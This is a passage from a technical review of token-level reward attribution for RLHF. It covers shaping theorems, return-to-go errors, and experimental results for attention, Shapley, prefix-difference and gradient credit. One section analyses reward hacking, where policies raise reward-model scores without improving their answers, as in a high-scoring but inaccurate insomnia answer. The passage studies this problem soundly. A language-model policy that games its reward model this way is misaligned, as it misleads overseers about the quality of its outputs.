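to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Their theorem states that this leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged for every choice of $\Phi$. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves a converse: any other added reward can make a worse policy optimal, unless one assumes more about the task.

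*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives a short proof of the first part. Without discounting ($\gamma = 1$), the extra rewards from state $s_t$ to the final state $s_T$ add up to $\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_t)$, because the intermediate potentials cancel. If the final potential is zero, the sum is $-\Phi(s_t)$. This doesn't depend on what the policy does next, so every token available at $s_t$ gains or loses the same amount.

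The final potential has to be zero because a policy can influence how its response ends. Suppose two responses score 1.0 and 0.9 and their final potentials are 0.2 and 0.5. Adding these gives 1.2 and 1.4, so the worse response gets the higher reward. For tasks of finite length, the remedy is to set the potential to zero at the end, which Forbes and colleagues credit to Grześ. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) does this for conversations, with potentials of zero at the start and at the end. For example, if the potential is 0.3 after the first turn and 0.7 after the second, and the conversation ends after a third turn with an outcome of 1, the three turns get 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. If the outcome is 0, the third turn gets −0.7 instead, because it has to cancel the 0.7 already given.

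*Beyond Imitation* (2025) extends the result to soft Q-values, which describe policies that choose actions at random but favour better ones. Its proof covers deterministic tasks of finite length, including text generation, where appending a given token always leads to the same next state.

### Testing the invariance proofs

Chan and colleagues, Koo and colleagues and Cao and colleagues all appeal to this theorem. Chan and colleagues define the potential of a partial response as the attention-based credit of the tokens so far:

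$$\Phi(s_t) = R \sum_{i=1}^{t} w_i.$$

Each token's reward is then the difference between two successive potentials, as the theorem requires. The potential must also depend only on the state, which is the prompt plus the text so far, but the score $R$ and the weights $w_i$ both come from the finished response. The potential of a partial response therefore depends on how the response ends. Koo and colleagues' potential has the same fault, because it sums attributions computed on the whole response.

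Chan and colleagues could reply that each partial response has a single potential, because their notation treats the finished response as a function of the partial one. That is correct if the policy always picks its most likely token. But during training the policy samples tokens at random, and a token it wouldn't normally pick leads to a different response, which can change the weights of all the earlier tokens. The reward for the new token is then no longer the difference between two potentials. Chan and colleagues say one can instead take expectations over the possible endings, which would give a proper potential. Their method, however, computes rewards from the one ending the policy wrote.

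Cao and colleagues also cite the theorem, but their proof is simpler and valid. The Shapley values of a response add up to its score, so its total reward is the same as with a sparse reward. Every policy therefore has the same expected total, and the ranking of policies doesn't change. This argument needs no potential, and it also covers attention weights and softmax weights as long as they sum to 1. The conclusion of all three papers is therefore right, even though two of the proofs are wrong.

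The argument holds only without discounting, which is the setting all three papers use. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward at token 500 is worth less than 1% of the same reward at token 1, so moving rewards to earlier tokens would change the total.

### When a later token changes an earlier reward

With per-token rewards, training algorithms usually credit each token with its return-to-go, the sum of the rewards from that token onward, and drop the rewards on earlier tokens. This is sound if the policy's choice of token can't change those earlier rewards. Attributions don't meet this condition because they are computed on the finished response, so a later token can change the rewards on earlier ones. Equal totals therefore don't guarantee equivalent training, as they would if every token were credited with the total.

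Here is a constructed example. The policy has written token A and must choose a last token, x or y.

| Last token | Reward for A | Reward for the last token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| y | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The response with x is better. But at the last token, the return-to-go is 0.2 for x and 0.6 for y, so training makes y more likely. If x and y start out equally probable, the exact gradient for the logit of x is $0.5 \times 0.5 \times (1.0 - 0.8) = 0.05$. With the return-to-go, it is $0.5 \times 0.5 \times (0.2 - 0.6) = -0.10$, which is twice as large and has the wrong sign. Repeated updates would lead the policy to write y every time and score 0.8. The gradients differ because the return-to-go leaves out the reward for A, which is 0.6 higher with x.

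Shapley values can produce exactly these numbers. Suppose the blank text scores 0, and A, x and y score 0.5, −0.1 and 0.9 on their own. The Shapley value of x is the average of its effect when it comes first, −0.1, and its effect after A, 0.5, which is 0.2. For y the average is $(0.9 + 0.3)/2 = 0.6$. Here y scores well by itself, while x is good only in combination with A, much as "bad" helps only after "not". The Shapley value gives x half of the credit for the combination. The other half goes to A, so the return-to-go from x leaves it out.

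A value function doesn't correct the error. It learns to predict the average return-to-go before the last token, which is 0.4 when x and y are equally likely, so x gets an advantage of −0.2 and y gets 0.2. Keeping part of the score as a final reward helps, but in this example training favours x only if $\beta$ is below one third. With $\beta = 0.8$, x gets a return of 0.36 and y gets 0.64.

The zero point matters here too. Suppose the splits in the table come from multiplying weights by the score, as in attention-based credit, and every score falls by 1. The totals are then 0 for x and −0.2 for y, and the rewards for the last token are 0 and −0.15. Training now favours x instead of y, even though the reward model's preferences haven't changed.

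Even a uniform split has this problem when responses differ in length. Suppose that after ten tokens the policy can complete either a 20-token response that scores 1.0 or a 100-token response that scores 0.8. At the eleventh token, the return-to-go is half of 1.0 for the short response, or 0.5, and 90% of 0.8 for the long one, or 0.72, so training favours the long response despite its lower score. If every score were 3 points lower, the returns-to-go would be −1.0 and −1.98, and training would favour the short one.

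Putting the earlier rewards back would correct the updates, but every token would then be credited with the response's total reward, as with a sparse reward, and the attribution would have no effect.

Researchers have met a similar problem in other kinds of reinforcement learning. As Forbes and colleagues recount, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed potentials that depend on actions and time as well as states. Behboudian and colleagues later proved that this method keeps the first action optimal but not necessarily the later ones. The same pattern appears in the x-or-y example, where the return-to-go at the first token is the full total and only the choice of the last token goes wrong. Forbes and colleagues extend the theorem to potentials that depend on almost any variable, but require the added rewards to be "future-agnostic". Attributions of a finished response appear to violate that requirement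 because they depend on tokens the policy hasn't written yet.

The example shows that the error can occur, but not how common or large it is. One could measure it by sampling several continuations of each of a set of partial responses from training and computing the attributions for each completed response. If the combined reward of the earlier tokens hardly depends on the next token, the return-to-go is nearly sound.

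### Why prefix differences escape the problem

A prefix difference depends only on the text so far. In the example, A scores 0.5 on its own, so it gets a reward of 0.5 whatever comes next. The last token then gets 0.5 if it is x and 0.3 if it is y. Training favours x, whose reward is higher by 0.2, the same as the difference between the totals.

The theorem of Ng and colleagues applies here. The potential is the reward model's score for the text so far, and it drops to zero when the response ends. Adding the shaping reward to the sparse reward gives exactly the prefix differences, which sum to the response's score minus the score of the prompt alone. *R3HF* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2024), which uses the same prefix differences as RED, argues that subtracting the prompt's score is harmless because it depends only on the prompt. This is correct, since every response to the same prompt loses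 the same amount.

The return-to-go at token $t$ is $r(x,y) - r(x,y_{<t})$, where $y_{<t}$ is the text before the token. The policy can no longer change the second term, so prefix differences don't alter what it should learn. They can reduce the noise in its updates, as a value function does, but would add little if the value function already made perfect predictions. Forbes and colleagues cite a related result by Wiewiora, who proved that potential-based shaping is equivalent to a well-chosen starting point for learning.

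The theorem holds for any potential, so the best policy would stay the same even if the reward model's scores for unfinished text were random numbers, though learning would probably be slower. Invariance is therefore not evidence that those scores are meaningful. Ng and colleagues suggest using the best achievable future reward from each state as the potential, when it is known.

Further processing can break the guarantee. *PAMT* computes gains from prefixes but spreads each gain evenly over the step's tokens. In a two-token step, the first token gets half of the gain, even though the gain also depends on the second token. The return-to-go at the second token therefore omits that half. Assigning the whole gain to the step's last token avoids this.

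Normalising over the whole response has a similar effect. *RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) splits a reasoning trace into segments and measures how each one changes the model's probability of producing a reference answer and solution. It then normalises these changes over the whole trace. If a trace has two segments and each contributes 0.4, each gets half of the reward. If the second contributes only 0.1, the first segment's share rises to 80%, although its text is the same.

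### RUDDER and return-equivalent redistribution

R3HF and RREDCoT both build on *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018), which developed a general theory of moving a delayed reward to earlier steps. Two tasks are return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected total reward in both. Return-equivalent tasks have the same optimal policies. Unlike the shaping theorem, this result holds even when a reward depends on the whole sequence, so it also covers attention-based credit and Shapley values.

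Return equivalence alone doesn't make the return-to-go safe, because the x-or-y rewards are return-equivalent to a sparse reward. Arjona-Medina and colleagues' second theorem also requires each reward to depend only on the current and previous states and actions. In text generation, this rules out rewards that change with later tokens.

Their theory also defines the best redistribution, which leaves an expected future reward of zero after every step. Let $q(s,a)$ be the expected final reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$. They prove that a redistribution is optimal exactly when the expected reward at each step is the change in this expectation:

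$$\mathbb{E}[r_t] = q(s_t,a_t) - q(s_{t-1},a_{t-1}).$$

In the example, if x and y are equally likely, the expected final score after A is 0.9. The last token should therefore get a reward of 0.1 if it is x and −0.1 if it is y. A learner could then judge each token by its immediate reward instead of its return-to-go.

RUDDER approximates this by training a recurrent network to predict the final reward at every step and using the differences between successive predictions as rewards. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also considered integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, but they prefer prediction differences because the other two methods use information from later in the sequence, which can make the rewards vary a lot. They treat this as a problem of noise, but the x-or-y example shows that later information can also push the policy in the wrong direction on average.

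R3HF cites RUDDER in support of its prefix differences, but RUDDER trains its network to predict the final reward from incomplete sequences, while R3HF uses a reward model trained on complete responses to score incomplete ones. Both methods are guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. The faster learning predicted by RUDDER's theory depends on how well the prefix scores predict the final score, and ordinary reward-model training doesn't ensure that they predict it well.

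### Rewards added to the advantage

P2T's update uses neither the total nor the return-to-go. For token $i$ of response $n$, it computes

$$\tilde A_{n,i} = \hat A_n + \alpha\, r_{n,i},$$

where $\hat A_n$ is the GRPO advantage from the correctness of the final answer, $r_{n,i}$ is the token's P2T reward and $\alpha$ is 1 by default. The token rewards don't replace the final reward, and they don't add up to a fixed amount. In a step with $n_s$ tokens, they sum to $(n_s + \eta)R_s$. A step that scores 1 therefore adds 100.5 if it has 100 tokens and 200.5 if it has 200. The argument from equal totals doesn't apply, and neither does the shaping theorem.

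The added term favours tokens that raise the score of their own step, whether or not they improve the final answer. If every response in a group is correct, the GRPO advantages are all zero, and the update depends only on the process reward model. If a response fails and has an advantage of −1, a token in a step that scores 1.5 still has a total advantage of at least 0.5, so training reinforces it. This is useful if the step was good and a later one caused the failure, but harmful if the process reward model misjudged the step. The paper recommends a smaller $\alpha$, or one that grows during training, when the process reward model is less reliable.

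Shifting the zero point also affects P2T. If every step score rises by 3, a token with no influence gains 3.0 and one with 20% of its step's influence gains 3.3. The shared 3.0 cancels on average, but the extra 0.3 rewards the second token for its influence, even if that token lowered the score.

Multiplying the advantage by weights, as ARCA does, avoids the zero-point problem and always gives a token the same sign as its response's advantage. But a token's reward can still depend on the tokens after it. Suppose a group contains the response with x and the response with y, with advantages of 1 and −1. If each token's weight is its fraction of the total, x gets 0.2 and y gets −0.75, which are both in the right direction. Token A gets 0.8 in the first response and −0.25 in the second, a net reward of 0.55, even though it appears in both and so can't be why one scored higher. With equal weights,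 A's two rewards would cancel.

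## Training results with attention, Shapley and prefix-score credit

In published experiments, policies trained with attribution-based rewards have usually ended with higher scores than policies trained with a sparse reward. Some of that gain may come from spreading the reward over the response, which a uniform split also does. Most of the experiments don't include a uniform split as a comparison, so they can't show that the attribution itself helped.

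### Spreading the reward or attributing it

Chan and colleagues ran early experiments of this kind, published in 2024, with models that are now far behind the best ones. They trained policies with PPO on three tasks and changed only how the reward was spread over the tokens, keeping its total the same. GPT-2 wrote film reviews and got its reward from a sentiment classifier. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, summarised Reddit posts. For dialogue, an OpenLLaMA policy with 7 billion parameters learned from a reward model with 3 billion, trained on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. The table gives the average reward during training with 95% confidence intervals:

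| Task | Sparse reward | Uniform split | Attention-based credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 7.21 ± 0.39 | 6.60 ± 0.19 | 8.32 ± 0.16 |
| Summaries | 9.03 ± 0.13 | 9.03 ± 0.15 | 9.18 ± 0.17 |
| Dialogue | 5.78 ± 0.14 | 6.44 ± 0.06 | 6.55 ± 0.04 |

In dialogue, attention-based credit gained 0.77 points over the sparse reward. The uniform split gained 0.66 without any information about which tokens mattered, so attribution can account for only about a seventh of the gain. On film reviews, the uniform split did worse than the sparse reward, so the way attention distributed the reward mattered there. The differences on summaries are too small to interpret.

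These averages cover all of training, so they depend on how fast the policy learns as well as how good it ends up. On film reviews, the policy trained with attention-based credit reached the sparse-reward policy's best score in fewer than half as many steps.

PPO's usual estimate of the advantage suggests why a uniform split can help. Without discounting, it is

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{k=0}^{T-t} \lambda^k \big[r_{t+k} + V(s_{t+k+1}) - V(s_{t+k})\big],$$

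where $s_t$ is the text before token $t$, $V$ is the value function's prediction and $\lambda$ is a setting between 0 and 1. Suppose $\lambda = 0.95$ and the value function is still untrained and predicts 0 everywhere. If a 200-token response earns a score of 2 at the end, the first token's advantage is about 0.00007. With a uniform split it is about 0.2. For a 20-token response the two numbers are 0.75 and 1.28, so the difference is much smaller. Spreading the reward should therefore help most with long responses and a poor value function.

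Chan and colleagues' test of response length fits this explanation. They forced the film reviews into set length ranges, from 20–30 tokens up to 140–160. As length increased, more of the sparse-reward runs failed, although the successful ones did about as well as those at shorter lengths. All the dense rewards, including the uniform split, stayed stable. They didn't search extensively for better settings, so some of the failures may have been avoidable.

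On film reviews, the policy's own attention weights did slightly better than a uniform split and about as well as a sparse reward. An uneven split alone therefore doesn't explain the success of the reward model's weights, but their position in the response might. In the film-review example from the SCAR experiments, attention-based credit is concentrated near the end of the sentence, where a sparse reward also arrives. Giving each position its average attention weight over many responses, regardless of the words there, would test this explanation.

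AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic judge, preferred the attention-credit policy's dialogue responses to the sparse-reward policy's 69.3% of the time. The attention-credit policy was not compared in this way with the uniform-split policy, which had achieved most of the same gain in reward.

### Shapley credit and its cost

Cao and colleagues compared Shapley credit with the same three alternatives in 2025, using PPO and five random seeds. For film reviews and dialogue they used Chan and colleagues' code, with GPT-2 and the same 7-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA policy. They had difficulty reproducing the earlier summarisation results and switched to other code, with a policy and a reward model of about 1 billion parameters each. The reward model agreed with about 74% of the human preferences in its validation data. These are the average scores of the trained policies on test prompts:

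| Task | Sparse reward | Uniform split | Shapley credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 6.86 ± 0.86 | 7.73 ± 0.02 | 9.27 ± 0.00 |
| Summaries | 1.60 ± 0.11 | 1.68 ± 0.02 | 4.35 ± 0.11 |
| Dialogue | 6.93 ± 0.00 | 6.17 ± 0.00 | 7.31 ± 0.01 |

On summaries, attention-based credit scored 2.85. Splitting the reward uniformly across tokens hardly improved on the sparse reward, so spreading the reward can't explain why attention and Shapley credit scored much higher. This is good evidence that the attribution itself can improve results.

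The reported variation between seeds is surprisingly small, since five independent PPO runs would rarely produce 7-billion-parameter policies whose average scores agree to two decimal places. The ± values in the dialogue row may come from repeated evaluations of one policy, in which case they are weak evidence of how much results vary between training runs.

Language-model judges also preferred the Shapley-credit policies, though less strongly than one might expect from the scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose their summaries 61.2% of the time over those of the sparse-reward policy and 60.3% over those of the attention-credit policy. In dialogue, GPT-4 Turbo preferred their responses 56.3% of the time over sparse reward and 54.9% over attention credit.

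The main drawback of Shapley credit is the extra calls to the reward model. On summaries, which were limited to 53 tokens, 1,000 training steps took 48 GPU hours with single tokens as units and 7 with phrases. The two versions learned about equally well per step. Per GPU hour, the token version did worse than attention-based credit, while the phrase version did better than all the alternatives. Each curve in this comparison comes from a single run. The number of calls grows with the square of the number of units, so the advantage may not hold for long responses unless the units also get longer.

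### Searching for a mixture

Koo and colleagues mixed Shapley values, LIME coefficients, attention weights and the sparse score, and used their Bayesian search to choose mixing weights that sum to 1. The first five of the 25 trials used a Sobol sequence, which spreads the mixtures evenly over the possible range.

Each trial's average reward on validation prompts is a data point for a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the reward for every untried mixture and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The next trial uses the mixture with the largest expected improvement, which may have a high predicted reward or a very uncertain one. After the search, PPO trains a policy with the best mixture.

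Each trial starts from the best policy found so far, not from the original one. This saves computation but makes the comparison between mixtures unreliable. A mixture tried in trial 17 can look better than one tried in trial 3 simply because its policy has had more training.

Koo and colleagues used the OpenLLaMA setup on HH-RLHF. For UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI preferences, they used a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 policy and a 1-billion-parameter reward model. The win rates below compare each policy with the model before reinforcement learning. They come from AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, and are corrected for length.

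| Reward | HH-RLHF score | HH-RLHF win rate | UltraFeedback score | UltraFeedback win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 5.94 | 48.7% | 4.35 | 57.64% |
| Attention | 6.24 | 51.40% | 4.42 | 61.40% |
| Shapley | 5.91 | 53.95% | 4.46 | 53.81% |
| LIME | 5.86 | 54.36% | 4.46 | 59.20% |
| Shapley and LIME, searched | 6.58 | 56.28% | 4.51 | 64.82% |
| All three, searched | 5.74 | 51.00% | 4.44 | 59.64% |

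The searched mixture of Shapley values and LIME had the highest score on both datasets. Adding attention to the mixture made the results worse, even though the search could have given it zero weight. Koo and colleagues conclude that 25 trials probably weren't enough for the larger search space. The search also uses extra training data, up to a second pass over the dataset, so part of its gain could come from more training. Choosing mixtures at random for the same number of trials would have been a useful comparison.

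The experiments also lack a comparison with a uniform split. This matters because the softmax gives tokens nearly equal weights when their attributions are small. If that happened, the Shapley and LIME rewards were close to uniform, and their results show little about how useful the attributions are.

### Prefix differences on newer models

The largest set of experiments is for RED, which Li and colleagues presented at EMNLP, a language-processing conference, in November 2025. They used LLaMA-7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B for chat, summaries and a task that combines helpfulness with safety. For chat they used Nectar, a dataset in which GPT-4 ranked seven responses to each prompt. The last column compares each policy with the same model before reinforcement learning, again with GPT-4 as the judge:

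| Starting model | Reward | Test score | GPT-4: wins / losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | Sparse | 1.455 | 33.5% / 31.5% |
| LLaMA-7B | Attention | −0.428 | 28.5% / 31.5% |
| LLaMA-7B | Prefix differences | 3.475 | 59.5% / 20.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | Sparse | 3.965 | 38.0% / 25.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | Attention | 2.482 | 28.0% / 52.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | Prefix differences | 5.625 | 44.5% / 31.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sparse | 4.155 | 28.5% / 22.0% |
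| Qwen2.5-7B | Prefix differences | 4.504 | 33.5% / 28.5% |

Prefix differences produced the highest score with every starting model, but in GPT-4 evaluations they clearly helped only the oldest one. With Llama 3, wins exceeded losses by 13 points, compared with 12.5 for the sparse reward, and with Qwen the margin was slightly smaller than for the sparse reward. When GPT-4 was used to compare the two Llama 3 policies directly, however, prefix differences won by 41% to 29%.

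On summaries, the gains in score were small for LLaMA-7B (0.218 to 0.222) and Llama 3 (1.883 to 1.986) but large for Qwen (0.623 to 1.668). Li and colleagues also asked 20 participants ten questions per dataset, each with three candidate responses. For chat, participants chose the prefix-difference policy's response 42% of the time and the sparse-reward policy's 23.5% of the time. For summaries, the figures were 46.5% and 36.5%.

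Using prefix-score differences as rewards doesn't change which policy is best, so any gain must come from faster or more reliable learning. The chat policies trained on only 5,000 prompts for three epochs. A longer run with the sparse reward would show whether it catches up.

Two further tests on chat data suggest that the exact division of the reward among tokens isn't very important. In the first, Li and colleagues added random noise to the token rewards, as large as the variation among those rewards, and adjusted the last token's reward to keep the total correct. Training still worked better than with a sparse reward. Random errors largely average out over many responses, though, so this doesn't show that systematic errors are harmless.

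The second test added back the score of the prompt alone, which prefix differences subtract from the total, and spread it evenly over the tokens. This reduced the LLaMA-7B policy's score from 3.475 to 2.772. In theory, the subtraction shouldn't affect which policy is best, so the 0.7-point difference suggests that details of training, or chance, can matter as much as the choice of attribution method.

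Human annotators rated 97% of the token rewards as reasonable. This measures plausibility in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, not whether the rewards reflect what the reward model computes.

The safety task used separate models to score helpfulness and harm. In all four comparisons with PPO, prefix differences reduced the harm score. With RLOO, a simpler algorithm that compares each response with others to the same prompt, prefix differences raised helpfulness from 1.33 to 2.27 but also raised harm from 0.85 to 2.05. The combined reward that the policy was trained on, which is half the difference between helpfulness and harm, fell from 0.24 to 0.11.

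### Sentence shares and learned allocation

Annotators usually judge claims and sentences, not single tokens. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, argue that dividing a noisy response-level score too finely amplifies the noise. Their method first divides the score among sentences. To set each sentence's share, it replaces the sentence with several variants, records how the score changes, and applies a bargaining formula. A small network then divides each sentence's share among its tokens.

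That network learns along with the policy, so its weights aren't an attribution of the reward model's score. The loss in the paper multiplies each token's advantage by the negative logarithm of its probability. If the network simply minimised this loss for a response with a positive advantage, it would give the most weight to tokens to which the policy already assigned high probability, where there is least to learn. The implementation clips the weights, which limits this effect.

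Chen and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B on HH-RLHF with a 2-billion-parameter reward model. They compared the full method with other forms of credit and with versions that use only one of its two stages:

| Full method compared with | GPT-4o mini: wins / losses | Larger reward model: wins / losses |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward | 53.0% / 36.5% | 51.1% / 39.5% |
| Attention-based credit | 51.5% / 38.0% | 48.7% / 43.8% |
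| Shapley credit | 48.1% / 43.1% | 45.8% / 44.1% |
| Sentence shares only | 54.5% / 35.4% | 49.5% / 44.6% |
| Token shares only | 48.6% / 41.6% | 52.2% / 43.5% |

The full method won every comparison, but its lead over Shapley credit was small. With GPT-4o mini as judge, it beat sentence shares alone by about the same margin as the sparse reward, so sentence shares alone don't seem to improve responses much. Stability is a better reason to use them, since Chen and colleagues report that token shares alone were more prone to early instability at high learning rates.

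Another approach is to train a reward model on annotators' feedback about parts of a response. Cao and colleagues cite work by Wu and colleagues and by Lightman and colleagues that did this, and report that such rewards worked better than scores for whole responses. This approach avoids dividing a single score, but it requires costly labels and a new reward model, whereas attribution works with an existing one.

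### The same method with opposite results

Uniform splits and attention-based credit have both helped in some papers and hurt in others:

| Comparison with the sparse reward | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform split, film reviews | Cao and colleagues: 7.73 against 6.86 | Chan and colleagues: 6.60 against 7.21 |
| Uniform split, dialogue | Chan and colleagues: 6.44 against 5.78 | Cao and colleagues: 6.17 against 6.93 |
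| Attention-based credit, dialogue or chat | Koo and colleagues: 6.24 against 5.94 | Li and colleagues: −0.428 against 1.455 |

The uniform split's results may partly depend on what the papers measured. Chan and colleagues averaged the reward over training, while Cao and colleagues scored the finished policies. In dialogue, a uniform split could speed up learning at first but still lead to a worse final policy by favouring longer or shorter responses for reasons unrelated to their scores. Film reviews show the opposite pattern, perhaps because of other differences, such as batches of 128 responses instead of 16.

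The arbitrary zero point may be one reason attention-based credit did worse than the sparse reward. The LLaMA-7B model started with an average chat score of −1.8, so most of its token rewards would have been negative at first. But attention-based credit also did worse with Llama 3, which started at 2.5, so the zero point can't be the whole explanation. Li and colleagues suggest that attention weights don't capture what the reward model rewards.

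Shapley credit also gives inconsistent results. With the same dialogue policy and reward model, it scored 0.38 points higher than the sparse reward in Cao and colleagues' experiments but 0.03 lower in Koo and colleagues'. This could be because Koo and colleagues apply a softmax to the Shapley values, while Cao and colleagues use the signed values directly as rewards. The sparse-reward policy scored 6.93 in one paper and 5.94 in the other. That gap is larger than most of the differences between methods in this setup, so comparing scores across papers isn't a reliable way to rank the methods.

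### Does a dense reward speed up reward hacking?

A policy can learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes, so its score keeps rising while its responses stop improving or get worse. This is called over-optimisation or reward hacking. A method that raises the score faster could cause this sooner.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They found no more over-optimisation with attention-based credit than with a sparse reward, but say they didn't explore this fully. They also plotted reward against KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. Attention-based credit led to higher reward at almost every distance, and Cao and colleagues found the same advantage for Shapley credit on film reviews. These plots are evidence of efficient optimisation, but they can't rule out reward hacking, because the reward comes from the model that the policy may be exploiting.

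Koo and colleagues claim that rewards based on Shapley values and LIME avoid overfitting to the reward model. On HH-RLHF, the Shapley policy scored slightly lower than the sparse-reward policy but had a win rate about 5 points higher. On UltraFeedback, it scored higher (4.46 against 4.35) but had a lower win rate (53.81% against 57.64%). If the HH-RLHF result shows reduced overfitting, then Shapley credit increased overfitting on UltraFeedback.

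As a rough check, one can compare the preference that the Bradley-Terry model predicts from a gain in score with a judge's actual preferences. The table does this for dense-reward policies compared directly with sparse-reward policies, counting ties as half a win:

| Experiment | Gain in score | Predicted preference | Judge's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, dialogue (Chan and colleagues) | 0.77 | 68% | 69% |
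| Shapley, dialogue (Cao and colleagues) | 0.38 | 59% | 56% |
| Shapley, summaries (Cao and colleagues) | 2.75 | 94% | 61% |
| Prefix differences, chat, LLaMA-7B (Li and colleagues) | 2.02 | 88% | 57% |
| Prefix differences, chat, Llama 3 (Li and colleagues) | 1.66 | 84% | 56% |
| Prefix differences, summaries, Llama 3 (Li and colleagues) | 0.10 | 53% | 53% |

The calculation uses average scores, and the judges have their own errors and criteria. Even so, gains of less than one point agree well with the judges, while gains of more than 1.5 points greatly overstate the improvement. The disagreement is especially notable for chat, because GPT-4 both ranked the training responses and judged the results.

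An example from Koo and colleagues suggests one way scores can rise without better content. Four of their policies answered a question about treatments for insomnia. The answers that scored 4.63 and 6.5 break off in mid-sentence, while those that scored 8.63 and 9.31 are complete. Finishing in time improves an answer but has little to do with medical accuracy. The answer that scored 8.63 wrongly lists doxepin, an antidepressant, as a Z-drug, a class of sleeping pills.

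None of this shows that dense rewards cause more hacking than a sparse reward would at the same score. The policies with the largest gains may simply have moved further from their starting models, and a sparse reward might cause as much hacking at the same distance. In Li and colleagues' chat experiments, prefix differences produced a higher KL divergence than the sparse reward, and the policy trained with Chen and colleagues' full method also moved furthest from its starting model. A fair test would save policies throughout training with each kind of reward, match them by KL divergence, and have people or an independently trained reward model compare the matched pairs.

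## Training results with gradient credit

Gradient attributions take little enough computation to use on the long responses of reasoning models. Experiments in 2026 tested P2T, Grad2Reward and DATC, mostly by changing how GRPO divides credit among a response's tokens. All three methods beat plain GRPO in their developers' experiments. But the ablations give conflicting evidence on whether training needs to distinguish tokens that raised the score from tokens that lowered it.

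### Token credit from a process reward model

*Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* compares plain GRPO, which rewards a correct final answer with 1 and a wrong one with −1, with GRPO plus P2T's token rewards. The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks, with eight sampled answers per problem:

| Starting model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO and P2T |
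|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.3 | 48.0 | 53.8 |
| LLaMA3.2-3B-Instruct | 19.8 | 26.4 | 35.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 48.8 | 50.4 | 57.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, thinking mode | 63.3 | 66.7 | 69.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, non-thinking mode | 40.0 | 47.8 | 53.0 |

P2T improved every model on every benchmark, including a vision-language model on five further benchmarks. The gains were largest on competition problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B went from 28.8% to 40.3% on AIME24, but AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the model solved only three or four more.

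P2T also gives the policy new information, because it uses a process reward model, which plain GRPO doesn't use. An ablation on Qwen2.5-Math-7B separates the effect of this information from the effect of token credit. Giving every token in a step that step's score raised the average from 48.0 to 50.6. Adding token credit raised it to 53.8, so token credit accounts for 3.2 of the 5.8 points gained.

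This gain is large for such small bonuses. A 200-token step with a score of 1 already earns 200 points, and the bonuses add only 0.5. Halving the bonuses reduced accuracy only to 53.5, and doubling them reduced it to 53.2. Perhaps a few tokens in each step receive most of the bonus, so even a small total affects them strongly. Chance may also explain part of the gain, since the paper doesn't report how much results vary between training runs. The runs with bonuses of different sizes all scored between 53.2 and 53.8, so the result that most needs repeating is the 50.6 from the single run without token credit.

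The paper also compares P2T with two other sources of token rewards. PRIME trains its own reward model during reinforcement learning, using only the correctness of final answers. SPRO rewards tokens according to how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. On six mathematics and coding benchmarks, GRPO averaged 33.5, PRIME 36.0, SPRO 38.4 and P2T 40.7. Only P2T had a ready-made process reward model, which could explain its 2.3-point lead over SPRO, since step scores alone added 2.6 points in the ablation above.

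P2T also speeds up training. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, it matched GRPO's best accuracy on AIME25 in a quarter to a third of the steps. It also improved two models that had already been trained to convergence with outcome rewards. One of them, DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, gained 6.8 points on AIME24. The paper largely credits the finer division of reward, but these models were also learning from a process reward model for the first time.

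### Reward-model quality and the null embedding

The remaining ablations change one part of P2T at a time, again with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The default uses ReasonFlux-PRM-7B as the process reward model and the padding token as the null embedding.

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Default P2T | 53.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as the reward model | 52.4 |
| Skywork's 7B process reward model | 50.0 |
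| Mean of all vocabulary embeddings as the null embedding | 52.5 |
| Zero vector as the null embedding | 51.4 |
| End-of-turn token as the null embedding | 50.3 |
| Step scores only, no token credit | 50.6 |

The choice of reward model matters about as much as token credit does. P2T with Skywork's model did slightly worse than ReasonFlux's step scores without token credit. For the vision-language model, one process reward model raised the average from 54.9 to 57.5 and another only to 55.3. Some of these differences may come from the scale and zero point of the scores, because P2T adds raw step scores to the advantage. If training becomes unstable, the paper recommends checking that the reward model scores steps reliably on the training data.

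Whether token credit helps can depend on the null embedding. All four versions use gradients of the same reward model and differ only in the vector they compare each token with. Using the padding token raised the step-score result by 3.2 points, while using the end-of-turn token lowered it by 0.3. The zero vector, which turns the estimate into gradient times embedding, raised it by only 0.8. Someone who tried P2T with the zero vector alone might reasonably have concluded that token credit was hardly worth using.

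### A judge copied from the starting policy

Grad2Reward works on open-ended questions, where no rule can check the answer. Zhang and colleagues trained three small models on medical and scientific questions, each of which comes with its own list of grading criteria. The judge during training was a frozen copy of the policy's starting model, so the policy didn't learn from a stronger model's verdicts. For testing, they used a different and larger grader, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct. These are the scores on HealthBench, a set of health conversations, and ResearchQA, a set of scholarly questions from 75 fields:

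| Policy and test | Before training | GRPO | RuscaRL | Grad2Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, HealthBench | 32.2 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 44.5 |
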